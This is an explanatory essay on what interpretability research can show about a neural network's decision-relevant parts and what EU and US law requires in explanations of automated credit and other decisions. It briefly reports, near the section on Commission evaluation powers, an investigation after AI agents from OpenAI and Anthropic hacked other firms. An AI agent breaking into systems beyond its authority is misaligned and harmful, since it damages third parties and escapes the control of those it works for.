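# Decision-relevant parts of a neural network: what the law asks for and what interpretability can identify

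## What a network is made of and what it means for a part to matter

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. A training procedure automatically adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, over many examples, until the outputs come close to the ones the developer wants. Neural networks recommend music, support medical decisions and score applications for credit or work, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. Because the rules come from training rather than a specification, the people who build a network usually cannot say why it produced a particular result. Several laws nevertheless entitle people to an account of an automated decision, in phrases such as "the logic involved" or "the main elements of the decision". Interpretability is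 the research field that studies what happens inside networks. How much it can contribute to such an account depends on what parts a network has and what someone means by saying that one of them mattered.

### The parts of a network

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. Given some text, it predicts the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. It is tiny and old by 2026 standards, but researchers have studied its internals for years and still use it as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

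Its *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers set by training. Hugging Face, which distributes the model, gives their number as 124 million, and the calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives exactly 124,439,808. (Older texts give 117 million, a counting mistake that OpenAI corrected in notes copied on DagsHub.) An *activation* is a number that the network computes while processing a particular input. The network computes new activations for each input, using the same parameters.

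The computation is not hard to follow. For each token the network looks up a list of 768 numbers and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The result then passes through 12 layers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

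Here h_{ℓ−1} is the running list before layer ℓ, h′_ℓ is the list after the attention output is added, and h_ℓ is the list the layer passes on. Researchers call the running list the *residual stream*.

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of 12 *attention heads*, so the model's 12 layers have 144 heads in total. For each position in the text, a head calculates how strongly to draw on that position and each earlier one, then copies information in those proportions. Heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. The remaining term comes from an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which handles each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate units is a *neuron*, so the 12 MLP layers have 36,864 neurons. After the last layer, the network converts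 the stream into a score, or *logit*, for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The MLP layers account for 56.7 million of the parameters, the attention heads for 28.3 million, and the token lookup table for most of the rest.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 100,000 sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of them, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

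Anyone can download all of this and check it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can alter any number at any moment, yet still find that understanding "remains elusive". Part of the reason is that programmers specify the architecture, but further structure emerges in training, a distinction Kästner and Crook draw in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. GPT-2 small already had its twelve layers and 144 heads before training, when it could not yet handle the Mary and John example.

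### Four questions behind one word

A refused applicant who asks what was relevant to a network's decision most likely means the inputs, such as income, debts and length of employment. An engineer who has to repair the system may mean the parts inside it. Scores such as SHAP assign every input a share in the result. They identify influential inputs but, as Barez and colleagues note, do not show how the network processes them. Kästner and Crook illustrate this gap with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential region is correct but does not explain why a written word outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the inside of CLIP found neurons that respond both to images and to text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

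Explaining one decision is also different from explaining a general pattern. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces two strands of research to two questions: "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" A part can have a large effect across thousands of cases and none in the case at hand. This matters to anyone contesting a decision, because experiments on internal parts often report averages. The lead of 3.56 logits, for example, is an average, and we can infer little from it about any single sentence.

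A part is *necessary* if the result fails without it, and *sufficient* if the part alone gives the result. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, regard these notions as the building blocks of all successful explanations, and complain that work on explainable AI applies them inconsistently. Neither implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with two toy arrangements in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the AND arrangement, C switches on only when A and B are both on, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. In the OR arrangement, C switches on when at least one of them is on, so when both are on, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. An analyst who only removes parts will therefore find A and B in the AND arrangement but miss both in the OR arrangement, and the reverse is true for an analyst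 who only restores parts.

A part may also accompany a result without causing it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. Certain activations may predict refusal only because something earlier in the network produces both. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then they do affect refusal, at least on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that the same change would have reversed one particular answer, and Joshi and colleagues consider claims of that kind largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

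That sounds odd, because it is easy to run the same input again with one number changed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, had called counterfactuals easy to obtain in neural networks for this reason, and he is an author of both papers. The difficulty is probably less in rerunning the network than in identifying what the number represents. Changing it gives a definite new output, but the experiment doesn't guarantee that the number represents "harmful request" rather than something that usually occurs with it.

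### A network of three units

A very small example shows how far the answers can come apart. Take a bank whose network ends in three units with activations h1, h2 and h3, and which approves an application if

h1 + h2 + 50·h3 ≥ 1.

For one applicant, h1 = h2 = 1 and h3 = 0. Removing a unit means setting its activation to zero.

| Units removed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Approval |
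| h1 | 1 | Approval |
| h2 | 1 | Approval |
| h3 | 2 | Approval |
| h2 and h3 (h1 alone remains) | 1 | Approval |
| h1 and h3 (h2 alone remains) | 1 | Approval |
| h1 and h2 (h3 alone remains) | 0 | Refusal |

An analyst who ranks the units by weight will name h3, which has by far the largest weight but plays no part in this approval. One who removes a single unit at a time and watches the decision will conclude that no unit mattered, which is wrong because removing h1 and h2 together reverses the decision. One who asks which units are sufficient for the approval will name h1 and h2, each on its own. Removing one unit at a time also identifies h1 and h2 if the analyst watches the score, since removing either lowers it from 2 to 1, but the applicant received a decision, not a score.

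Small changes to the set-up can change whether and how a unit matters. If the threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the same applicant, with the same activations, is still approved, but h1 and h2 are now each necessary and neither is sufficient. For a different applicant with h1 = h2 = 0 and h3 = 0.1, h3 alone accounts for the result. Whether h3 matters in general therefore depends on how many such applicants the bank has, which cannot be determined from the weights. A fourth unit that always equals h1 but has a weight of zero would predict approvals exactly as well as h1 does without causing any of them.

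To remove a part, the analyst must choose a value to put in its place. Suppose h1 and h2 each average 0.5 over all applicants, and the analyst replaces them with those averages instead of with zero. The score is then 1, the approval stands, and the pair no longer looks necessary. Wang and colleagues preferred averages in their experiments, arguing that zero is arbitrary and that later parts of a network may rely on the usual value.

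Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination. In standard usage, the term refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to (*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, 2017). Mueller gives a stock example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either had held back, the bottle would still have broken, so by the test "would it have happened without this?" neither rock broke it. He worries that most causal experiments on networks apply this test to one part at a time and so systematically miss redundant causes.

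GPT-2 small has something close to the bank's three units. When Wang and colleagues removed its MLP layers one at a time, only the first made much difference to the sentences about Mary and John. When they removed all the others together, the right name went from leading by 3.56 logits to trailing by 1.1. They also removed the three attention heads that contributed most directly to the right name, and the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

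These cases only partly match the example of the two rocks. The heads that take over contribute mostly after the main ones are gone, which philosophers treat as a separate case called preemption, and eleven MLP layers may each make a small contribution without duplicating one another. Mueller himself cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet shown exact simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. He wrote that causes in networks usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. The danger is greatest when an analyst discards every part whose effect falls below a cut-off, or when, as at the bank, the only output that counts is a yes or a no.

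Even in the three-unit network, where every weight is known, which unit was relevant depends on the definition of relevance. Once someone chooses a definition, an analyst can compute the answer from the weights, at least in a network this small. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 2^144 possible sets to remove, or about 2 followed by 43 zeros. Nobody tests them all, so any finding about the model rests on the sets that someone chose to try. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise concludes that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts in the test. A claim that a component was "relevant" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the definition, the replacement value and the inputs.

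### From neurons to mechanisms

Researchers keep finding neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things, a property called *polysemanticity*, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads have it too. Such neurons are harder to describe than one that is active only on the word "blue" and shifts the output towards blue things when someone raises its activation. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks encode many more features than they have dimensions. A *feature* is a direction in a network's activations that stands for something a person can name. Two numbers allow only two directions at right angles, but three or more if the directions may overlap a little, and 768 numbers allow a vast quantity of directions that are nearly at right angles. Each feature then spreads over many neurons and each neuron serves many features, which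 does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. Whatever the cause, a reader could learn nothing from a sentence such as "neuron 2,041 in layer 7 was decisive", even if the neuron passed a test of necessity.

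*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find units that do carry meaning and to work out how a network computes with them. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic interpretability only if it engages with the network's internals and intervenes on them to establish causes and not only correlations. Sharkey and colleagues describe the procedure as reverse engineering, in which the analyst breaks the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests it. The result is often a *circuit*, a subset of parts and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means being able to use such knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, that the explanation should match the network's internal steps and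 not just its outputs, because two different procedures can give the same answers. They acknowledge that the project assumes networks learn procedures that people can understand, and argue that it is intractable if this assumption is false.

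## What a person affected by an automated decision must be told

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match a network's internal steps, but legislators have written for someone who has just lost a loan, a job or a phone contract and has to decide whether to contest the decision. In the European Union, that person's main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Newer EU rules on AI and consumer credit add to it. American credit law is older and narrower.

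### The GDPR right and the decisions it covers

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process their personal data, what data it holds about them and what it does with the data. Under Article 15(1)(h), the controller must disclose that it makes automated decisions and, "at least in those cases", give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person.

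"Those cases" are decisions covered by Article 22, which are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

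Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a credit score can itself be such a decision even when a bank decides whether to lend. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, C-634/21, a case about a German credit agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it makes, performs or ends a contract with the person. The agency then owes the explanation. Without this rule, the agency could argue that it only calculates the score and that the bank decides, and the bank could reply that it doesn't know how the agency calculates the score. How much reliance counts as strong depends on the facts of each case, so a lender whose staff actually weigh the score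 against other evidence may still fall outside Article 22.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which controllers may automate decisions, and to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The changes would have little bearing on what an explanation must contain. The proposal is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU has adopted the part that amends the AI Act, but the consultancy usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the rest only in the first half of 2027.

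### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The SCHUFA ruling left open what "the logic involved" means. The CJEU answered that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness.

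CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this information did not enable CK to understand how the company had arrived at its prediction about her.

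She still got nothing. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had done its duty, although the company had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court now had to work out what exactly the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
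- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

There was good reason to check the company's information, because the score it disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing, whereas the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court reasoned that if nobody could verify the information, any controller could supply false information and the right would be worthless.

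The expert's list would suit a scorecard, a simple model that awards points for each fact about a person and adds them up. Everything on the list might then fit on two pages. The judgment does not identify the kind of model the company used. A neural network's formula includes every weight, and even GPT-2 small has 124 million of them. There is also often no separate "value" for each factor, because the network combines the inputs from its first layers onwards.

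### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether a controller must disclose, among other things, the "parts of the algorithm" needed for transparency, and the "parameters and input variables" and their influence on the rating. Here "parameters" most likely means the criteria of the scoring system, not the weights of a network. The CJEU based its answer on the wording of the GDPR and the purpose of the right, and did not adopt either these items or the expert's list as a general minimum.

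The court compared the wording of the regulation's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information and the Romanian to relevant information, while the English and German words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles", which became central to the ruling. The court also considered the provision's purpose, since people can't contest a decision effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism functioned and of the result.

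The controller must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Under paragraph 59, a controller can't meet this duty by merely handing over a complex formula, "such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company therefore couldn't comply by sending a refused applicant its network's weights. Under paragraph 61, the complexity of the operations does not release the controller from its duty to explain, so an organisation can't excuse itself by saying that nobody understands its network.

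Paragraph 61 also requires that the person be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the addition fits the rest of the judgment, because a person could learn little about procedure or principles from a list of data alone.

"Actually applied" is probably the hardest requirement to meet when explaining a neural network. In CK's case, the company had described an equally weighted calculation whose result contradicted the assessment the operator seems to have received. The CJEU held that the right covers an explanation of any such difference, and that if the Vienna court finds one, the company must set out how it obtained the result of the "actual" profiling. A plausible account of some other procedure is not enough. This is a problem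 for post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training for a model that was not built to be readable. Many come from a simpler model that stands in for the network, and that model's procedure is not the one the controller applied.

Paragraph 62 of the judgment says that, in a profiling case like this one, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data "would have led to a different result". Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. In an invented example, a company might write that CK would have passed had she lived at her address for three years instead of one. The company can test this by changing the input and running the model again, without looking inside it. A statement confirmed this way is true of the actual model, whether that is a scorecard or a network with a billion weights.

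It is less clear that a counterfactual is enough on its own. The passage is a suggestion to the national court, and there is also a general duty to describe procedure and principles. Many different changes could have reversed CK's refusal, and the company would choose which to mention. When the score and the final decision come from different firms, the scoring agency can calculate how the score would have changed but may not know the operator's pass mark. Even so, a truthful counterfactual would have given CK far more to use in contesting the refusal than "equal weighting" did.

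### When the controller pleads a trade secret

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state can't decide the result in advance. Trade secrets still count in that balance, and under a recital to the GDPR, access should not adversely affect them, but this should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

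A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much of it the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's scores, such as those the expert had wanted for comparison, so a court may be able to check an explanation against material that CK never sees.

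The law firm A&O Shearman considers it unclear when and how controllers should use this procedure (*CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, Mondaq). If a controller had to turn to an authority each time it wanted to withhold a weight or a threshold, the authorities would have many cases to handle. The short explanation that paragraph 59 requires may avoid much of the conflict, because a controller can often describe its criteria, or a change that would have reversed the result, without revealing the model.

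### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right covering decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, rather than the provider that developed it. Annex III covers fields such as employment, education, migration and creditworthiness, but Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems in the annex's second point. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

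The deployer owes that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in reaching the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The system's role is largely a fact about the organisation, including whether an official could depart from the score and whether anyone did. The Act doesn't define "main elements", but the natural reading is the facts and criteria that carried the most weight in the decision. Nothing in the phrase refers to the components of a model.

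Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose case a human decided using a network's score. But it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 therefore adds less the more broadly courts read SCHUFA.

The right in Article 86 of the AI Act seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, although the date is hard to establish. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed much of the Act but did not amend Article 86. Under the new Article 113, the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026. The postponement to 2 December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the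 Sozialministerium (2025), gave the August date before the amendment. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, takes the view that the general date is unchanged and that only certain obligations have moved.

But Article 86 depends on the postponed provisions. It applies to "high-risk" systems, and Section 1 of Chapter III contains both the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk and the rule that exempts some of the systems on the list. It is odd to give people rights against a category of systems before the rules that define the category apply, even though Annex III is already published and the legislators named the sections they wished to delay.

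A larger obstacle is Article 111(2), which the same amendment rewrote. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new text. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the date on which Chapter III applies, the Act binds "operators", who include deployers, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. The date seems to be 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, so every such system in use today would predate it. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 does not bind anyone yet, regardless of the August date in Article 113.

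The exemption could last well beyond 2027. Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that one earlier unit is enough: under a recital to the regulation, if one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market in time, further units of the same design are exempt too. A lender could therefore adopt an old scoring model in 2029 and arguably owe no explanation under Article 86. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

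The exemption can arguably be read more narrowly. The recitals justify the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and they describe the exemption in terms of certification and putting products on the market, which have little to do with whether a bank can tell an applicant why it refused her. But "this Regulation shall apply to operators ... only if" is hard to confine to providers, and most published commentary treats the high-risk rules alike. Mayer Brown (2026) writes that the Act will apply to operators of systems already in service only after significant design changes. DAC Beachcroft and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describe the high-risk rules as postponed to December 2027. The point is unsettled, and someone refused credit in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article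 86 alone.

Enforcement is uncertain as well. Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Article 86 isn't on the Act's list of provisions that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, although member states may set penalties for other infringements.

### Rules for credit in Europe and the United States

People who apply for consumer credit in the EU have a clearer basis for requesting an explanation. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, applies from 20 November 2026 through each member state's legislation. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request human intervention from the creditor. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance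 and effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the creditor to review both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if a loan officer is involved, because the provision does not require the processing to be solely automated.

The American rule is older and requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a creditor that refuses an application must give the applicant a statement of the specific, principal reasons or tell them how to obtain one. The statement can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet internal standards. The duty is the same whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require the creditor to explain how or why a factor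 counted against them.

Because the duty is so specific, the commentary has to address how to pick the reasons out of a score, which the European texts do not. It accepts two methods, as well as others that give substantially similar results. A creditor may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These two methods can rank the factors differently. Suppose an applicant receives 10 points for income and 10 for length of employment, while applicants who just passed average 25 and 22, and all applicants average 28 and 35. The larger shortfall is in income under the first method (15 points against 12) and in employment under the second (25 against 18). With a long list of factors, the choice of average can determine which reasons appear in the letter at all. The choice of replacement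 value in the three-unit network raises the same problem, and here too both answers are correct relative to their baseline.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology are closer to the European model. The state's privacy regulator adopted them in 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. On request, a business must explain in plain language why it used the technology, how it used the output in the decision, and enough of the logic for the person to understand how the technology processed their information to produce that output. The rules protect trade secrets. They cover fewer bank loans than the word "lending" suggests,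 because the California statute excludes data that fall under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy.

The California text allows the explanation to include the "parameters" that generated the output. The more sensible reading of this word is criteria or settings, although for a neural network it could literally mean the weights. The explanation has to be in plain language and help a consumer understand, and a list of millions of decimal numbers would meet neither requirement.

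### Reasons, data and the inside of the network

These rules all concern a person's data and the grounds for a decision about them. None of them entitles an applicant to a list of neurons, attention heads or weights, and under *Dun & Bradstreet* such a list would be a poor answer even if correct. Whoever writes the explanation can therefore start with the inputs, the criteria and how the organisation used the result.

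Whether the explanation is true can still depend on what happens inside the network. Article 22(4) of the GDPR restricts automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as ethnic origin or health. Suppose a lender's network never receives an applicant's ethnic origin but computes something close to it from her name and address, and then relies on it. Neither an accurate list of inputs nor a true counterfactual about her income would tell her this, the fact most useful to her challenge. "The procedure and principles actually applied" could plausibly cover that fact, though the CJEU was not considering such a case. To establish it, someone would need to show that an activation in the network carries information about her ethnic origin and that it affected the result.

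The applicant is unlikely to run those tests, but a supervisory authority might. Article 58 of the GDPR gives it access to all the information it needs for its tasks, and the AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators. The table lists what the affected person can ask for.

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | What is owed | Object | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Art. 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person whose data it uses | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Data used; procedure and principles | 25 May 2018 |
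| AI Act Art. 86 | Deployer to a person whom the decision affects | Role of the AI system; main elements of the decision | Procedure; probably criteria | 2 August 2026 on the text of Art. 113; arguably no effect before 2 December 2027, and later for unchanged older systems |
| Consumer Credit Directive Art. 18(8) | Creditor to consumer | Explanation of the assessment, its logic, risks and effects | Procedure; effect on the decision | 20 November 2026, through national law |
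| US Regulation B | Creditor to refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Criteria | In force since the 1970s |
| California's automated decision rules | Business to consumer | Purpose, logic, and use of the output | Data used; procedure; output | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |

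## What developers must file and what a description of the architecture leaves out

An authority that wants to know whether a lender's network relies on ethnic origin will probably start with the developer's documents. The AI Act requires a file on every high-risk system and another on most general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Both must describe an architecture, but how much they must explain about the trained network depends largely on what the Act means by "parameters".

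### The file on a high-risk system

Annex IV, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended in July 2026, lists what the provider of a high-risk system must document. Under point 2(b), the provider must describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design decisions and the assumptions behind them, what the system should optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Point 2(c) also requires a description of the system architecture that explains how software components "build on or feed into each other".

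Under point 2(c), a whole neural network can be a single software component. A lender's supplier could therefore arguably meet the requirement with a diagram of three boxes: a program that collects the applicant's data, a neural network that calculates a score, and a program that compares the score with a pass mark. The diagram would not show the network's layers or weights.

Other parts of the file contain more about behaviour. The provider must describe the training data and their origin, the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes. It must also report how the system was tested, including for potentially discriminatory impacts, and attach dated and signed test reports. The file could therefore contain signs that a network infers ethnic origin from a name and address, but only if the provider compared results across ethnic groups.

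For credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III, nobody outside the company has to check the file before the system goes on sale, even once these postponed duties apply. Under Article 43, those providers follow Annex VI and assess their own documentation. Annex VII provides for an outside check by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that certifies products. A notified body may see the full training and test data where it needs them, and it may demand further tests or run its own. It can also obtain the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and subject to the law on trade secrets.

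### The file on a general-purpose model

Annex XI sets out what providers of general-purpose models must document for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Annex XII sets out what they must give *downstream providers*, the companies that build these models into their own products. Both annexes require "the architecture and number of parameters". Only Annex XI requires the design specifications and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable".

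A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns the two annexes into a questionnaire, the *Model Documentation Form*, which suggests a length for many of the answers.

| Item | Suggested length | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | 20 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Design specifications of the model | 100 words | AI Office, national authorities |
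| Training process, including "the relevance of different parameters" | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Reasons for key design choices in training | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | AI Office |
| Range for the number of parameters | One of eight boxes to tick | National authorities, downstream providers |

The four written answers total about 720 words, for models that may have more than a trillion parameters. Further items cover the data, computing power and energy, but none requires findings about what happens inside the trained network.

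A firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of such a model can expect even less detail, with about 20 words on the architecture and a parameter range such as 50 to 100 billion. It may request more if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own legal duties. Providers that have signed the code must normally answer within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of that part of the code, *Transparency Chapter*. The AI Office must also request the items meant for it, and national authorities can get theirs only through the AI Office.

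Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to demand documents and information well beyond what the form requires. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the office's enforcement powers took effect. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (an interface through which programs send inputs and receive outputs) or other technical means, including source code.

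Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, the access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and means to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. It may be as broad as the access the provider's own employees have, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging of the examiners' actions. Unlike a user of an ordinary API, an examiner with this access could remove or replace parts of a running network, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small.

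These powers cover general-purpose models, so they don't apply to a scoring network that a lender trained on its own customers' data. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market.

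### Three meanings of "parameters"

The Act doesn't define "parameters" and uses the word in more than one sense. Article 3 describes training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", which are its weights. Validation data serve, among other things, to tune the non-learnable parameters, which are settings that developers choose, such as the number of layers or the size of the steps in training. Engineers usually call these *hyperparameters*. The "number of parameters" in Annexes XI and XII must be the number of weights, since the form's sample answer is 7.3 × 10^10, far more than the number of settings developers choose. A notified body that obtains a trained model with "its relevant parameters" presumably also receives weights, because the model can't run without them.

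EU law on online platforms uses "parameter" in another sense, to mean a criterion, something about the user or the item that affects how a recommender system ranks content. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, including the criteria that are "most significant" in determining what a user sees. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples.

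An older regulation on marketplaces and search engines has the same usage, which the European Commission explains in its non-binding *Commission Notice Guidelines on ranking transparency* (2020). Under these guidelines, a company must list its main parameters and give reasons for their relative importance, based on "actual data on the relevance of the ranking parameters used". It doesn't have to disclose its algorithms, and the guidelines warn that too much detail may in effect leave users with no meaningful information.

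Annex IV's "relevance of the different parameters" could refer to weights, criteria or design settings, and the work involved differs enormously.

If it means weights, a provider would have to account for each of them. Just listing GPT-2 small's 124 million weights, without explaining any of them, would take about 2.5 million pages at fifty to a page. The size of a weight would be as poor a guide to its relevance as it was in the bank's three-unit network. This reading fits Article 3, but it makes the requirement impossible to meet in any useful way, and the legislators probably didn't intend that.

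If "parameters" means criteria, the provider of a credit-scoring system would state how much income, debts and length of employment matter to the score. That is probably what an authority would most like to know. This reading also fits the ranking guidelines, which use "relevance" and "parameters" together in this sense. The provider would have to measure each criterion's importance on the trained network, since nobody programmed it in.

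If the phrase means design settings, the provider would explain choices such as the number of layers or the length of training, which it knows without examining the finished network. The phrase's position favours this reading, because it appears in a list of design specifications, directly after what the system should optimise for. The form also favours it, because it places the nearly identical phrase from Annex XI under the training process. The form's sample answer describes a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict the next word in one pass over a large collection of text, and then makes ten passes over data on human preferences. The answer doesn't rank inputs or describe what the model learned.

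For general-purpose models, the available guidance points to design settings. That makes some sense, because a language model accepts any text and has no fixed list of criteria to rank. The form doesn't apply to Annex IV, where the question remains open, so the provider of a scoring system would be prudent to cover both its criteria and its design settings. A short statement on each takes little work, and a provider who explained the number of layers but not the role of income would find the file hard to defend before an authority.

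### One description for two models

GPT-2 small is a *transformer*, the design of attention and MLP steps that most language models share. In the 20 words that the form suggests, its architecture could read:

> Transformer model: 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP of 3,072 neurons; residual stream of 768 numbers.

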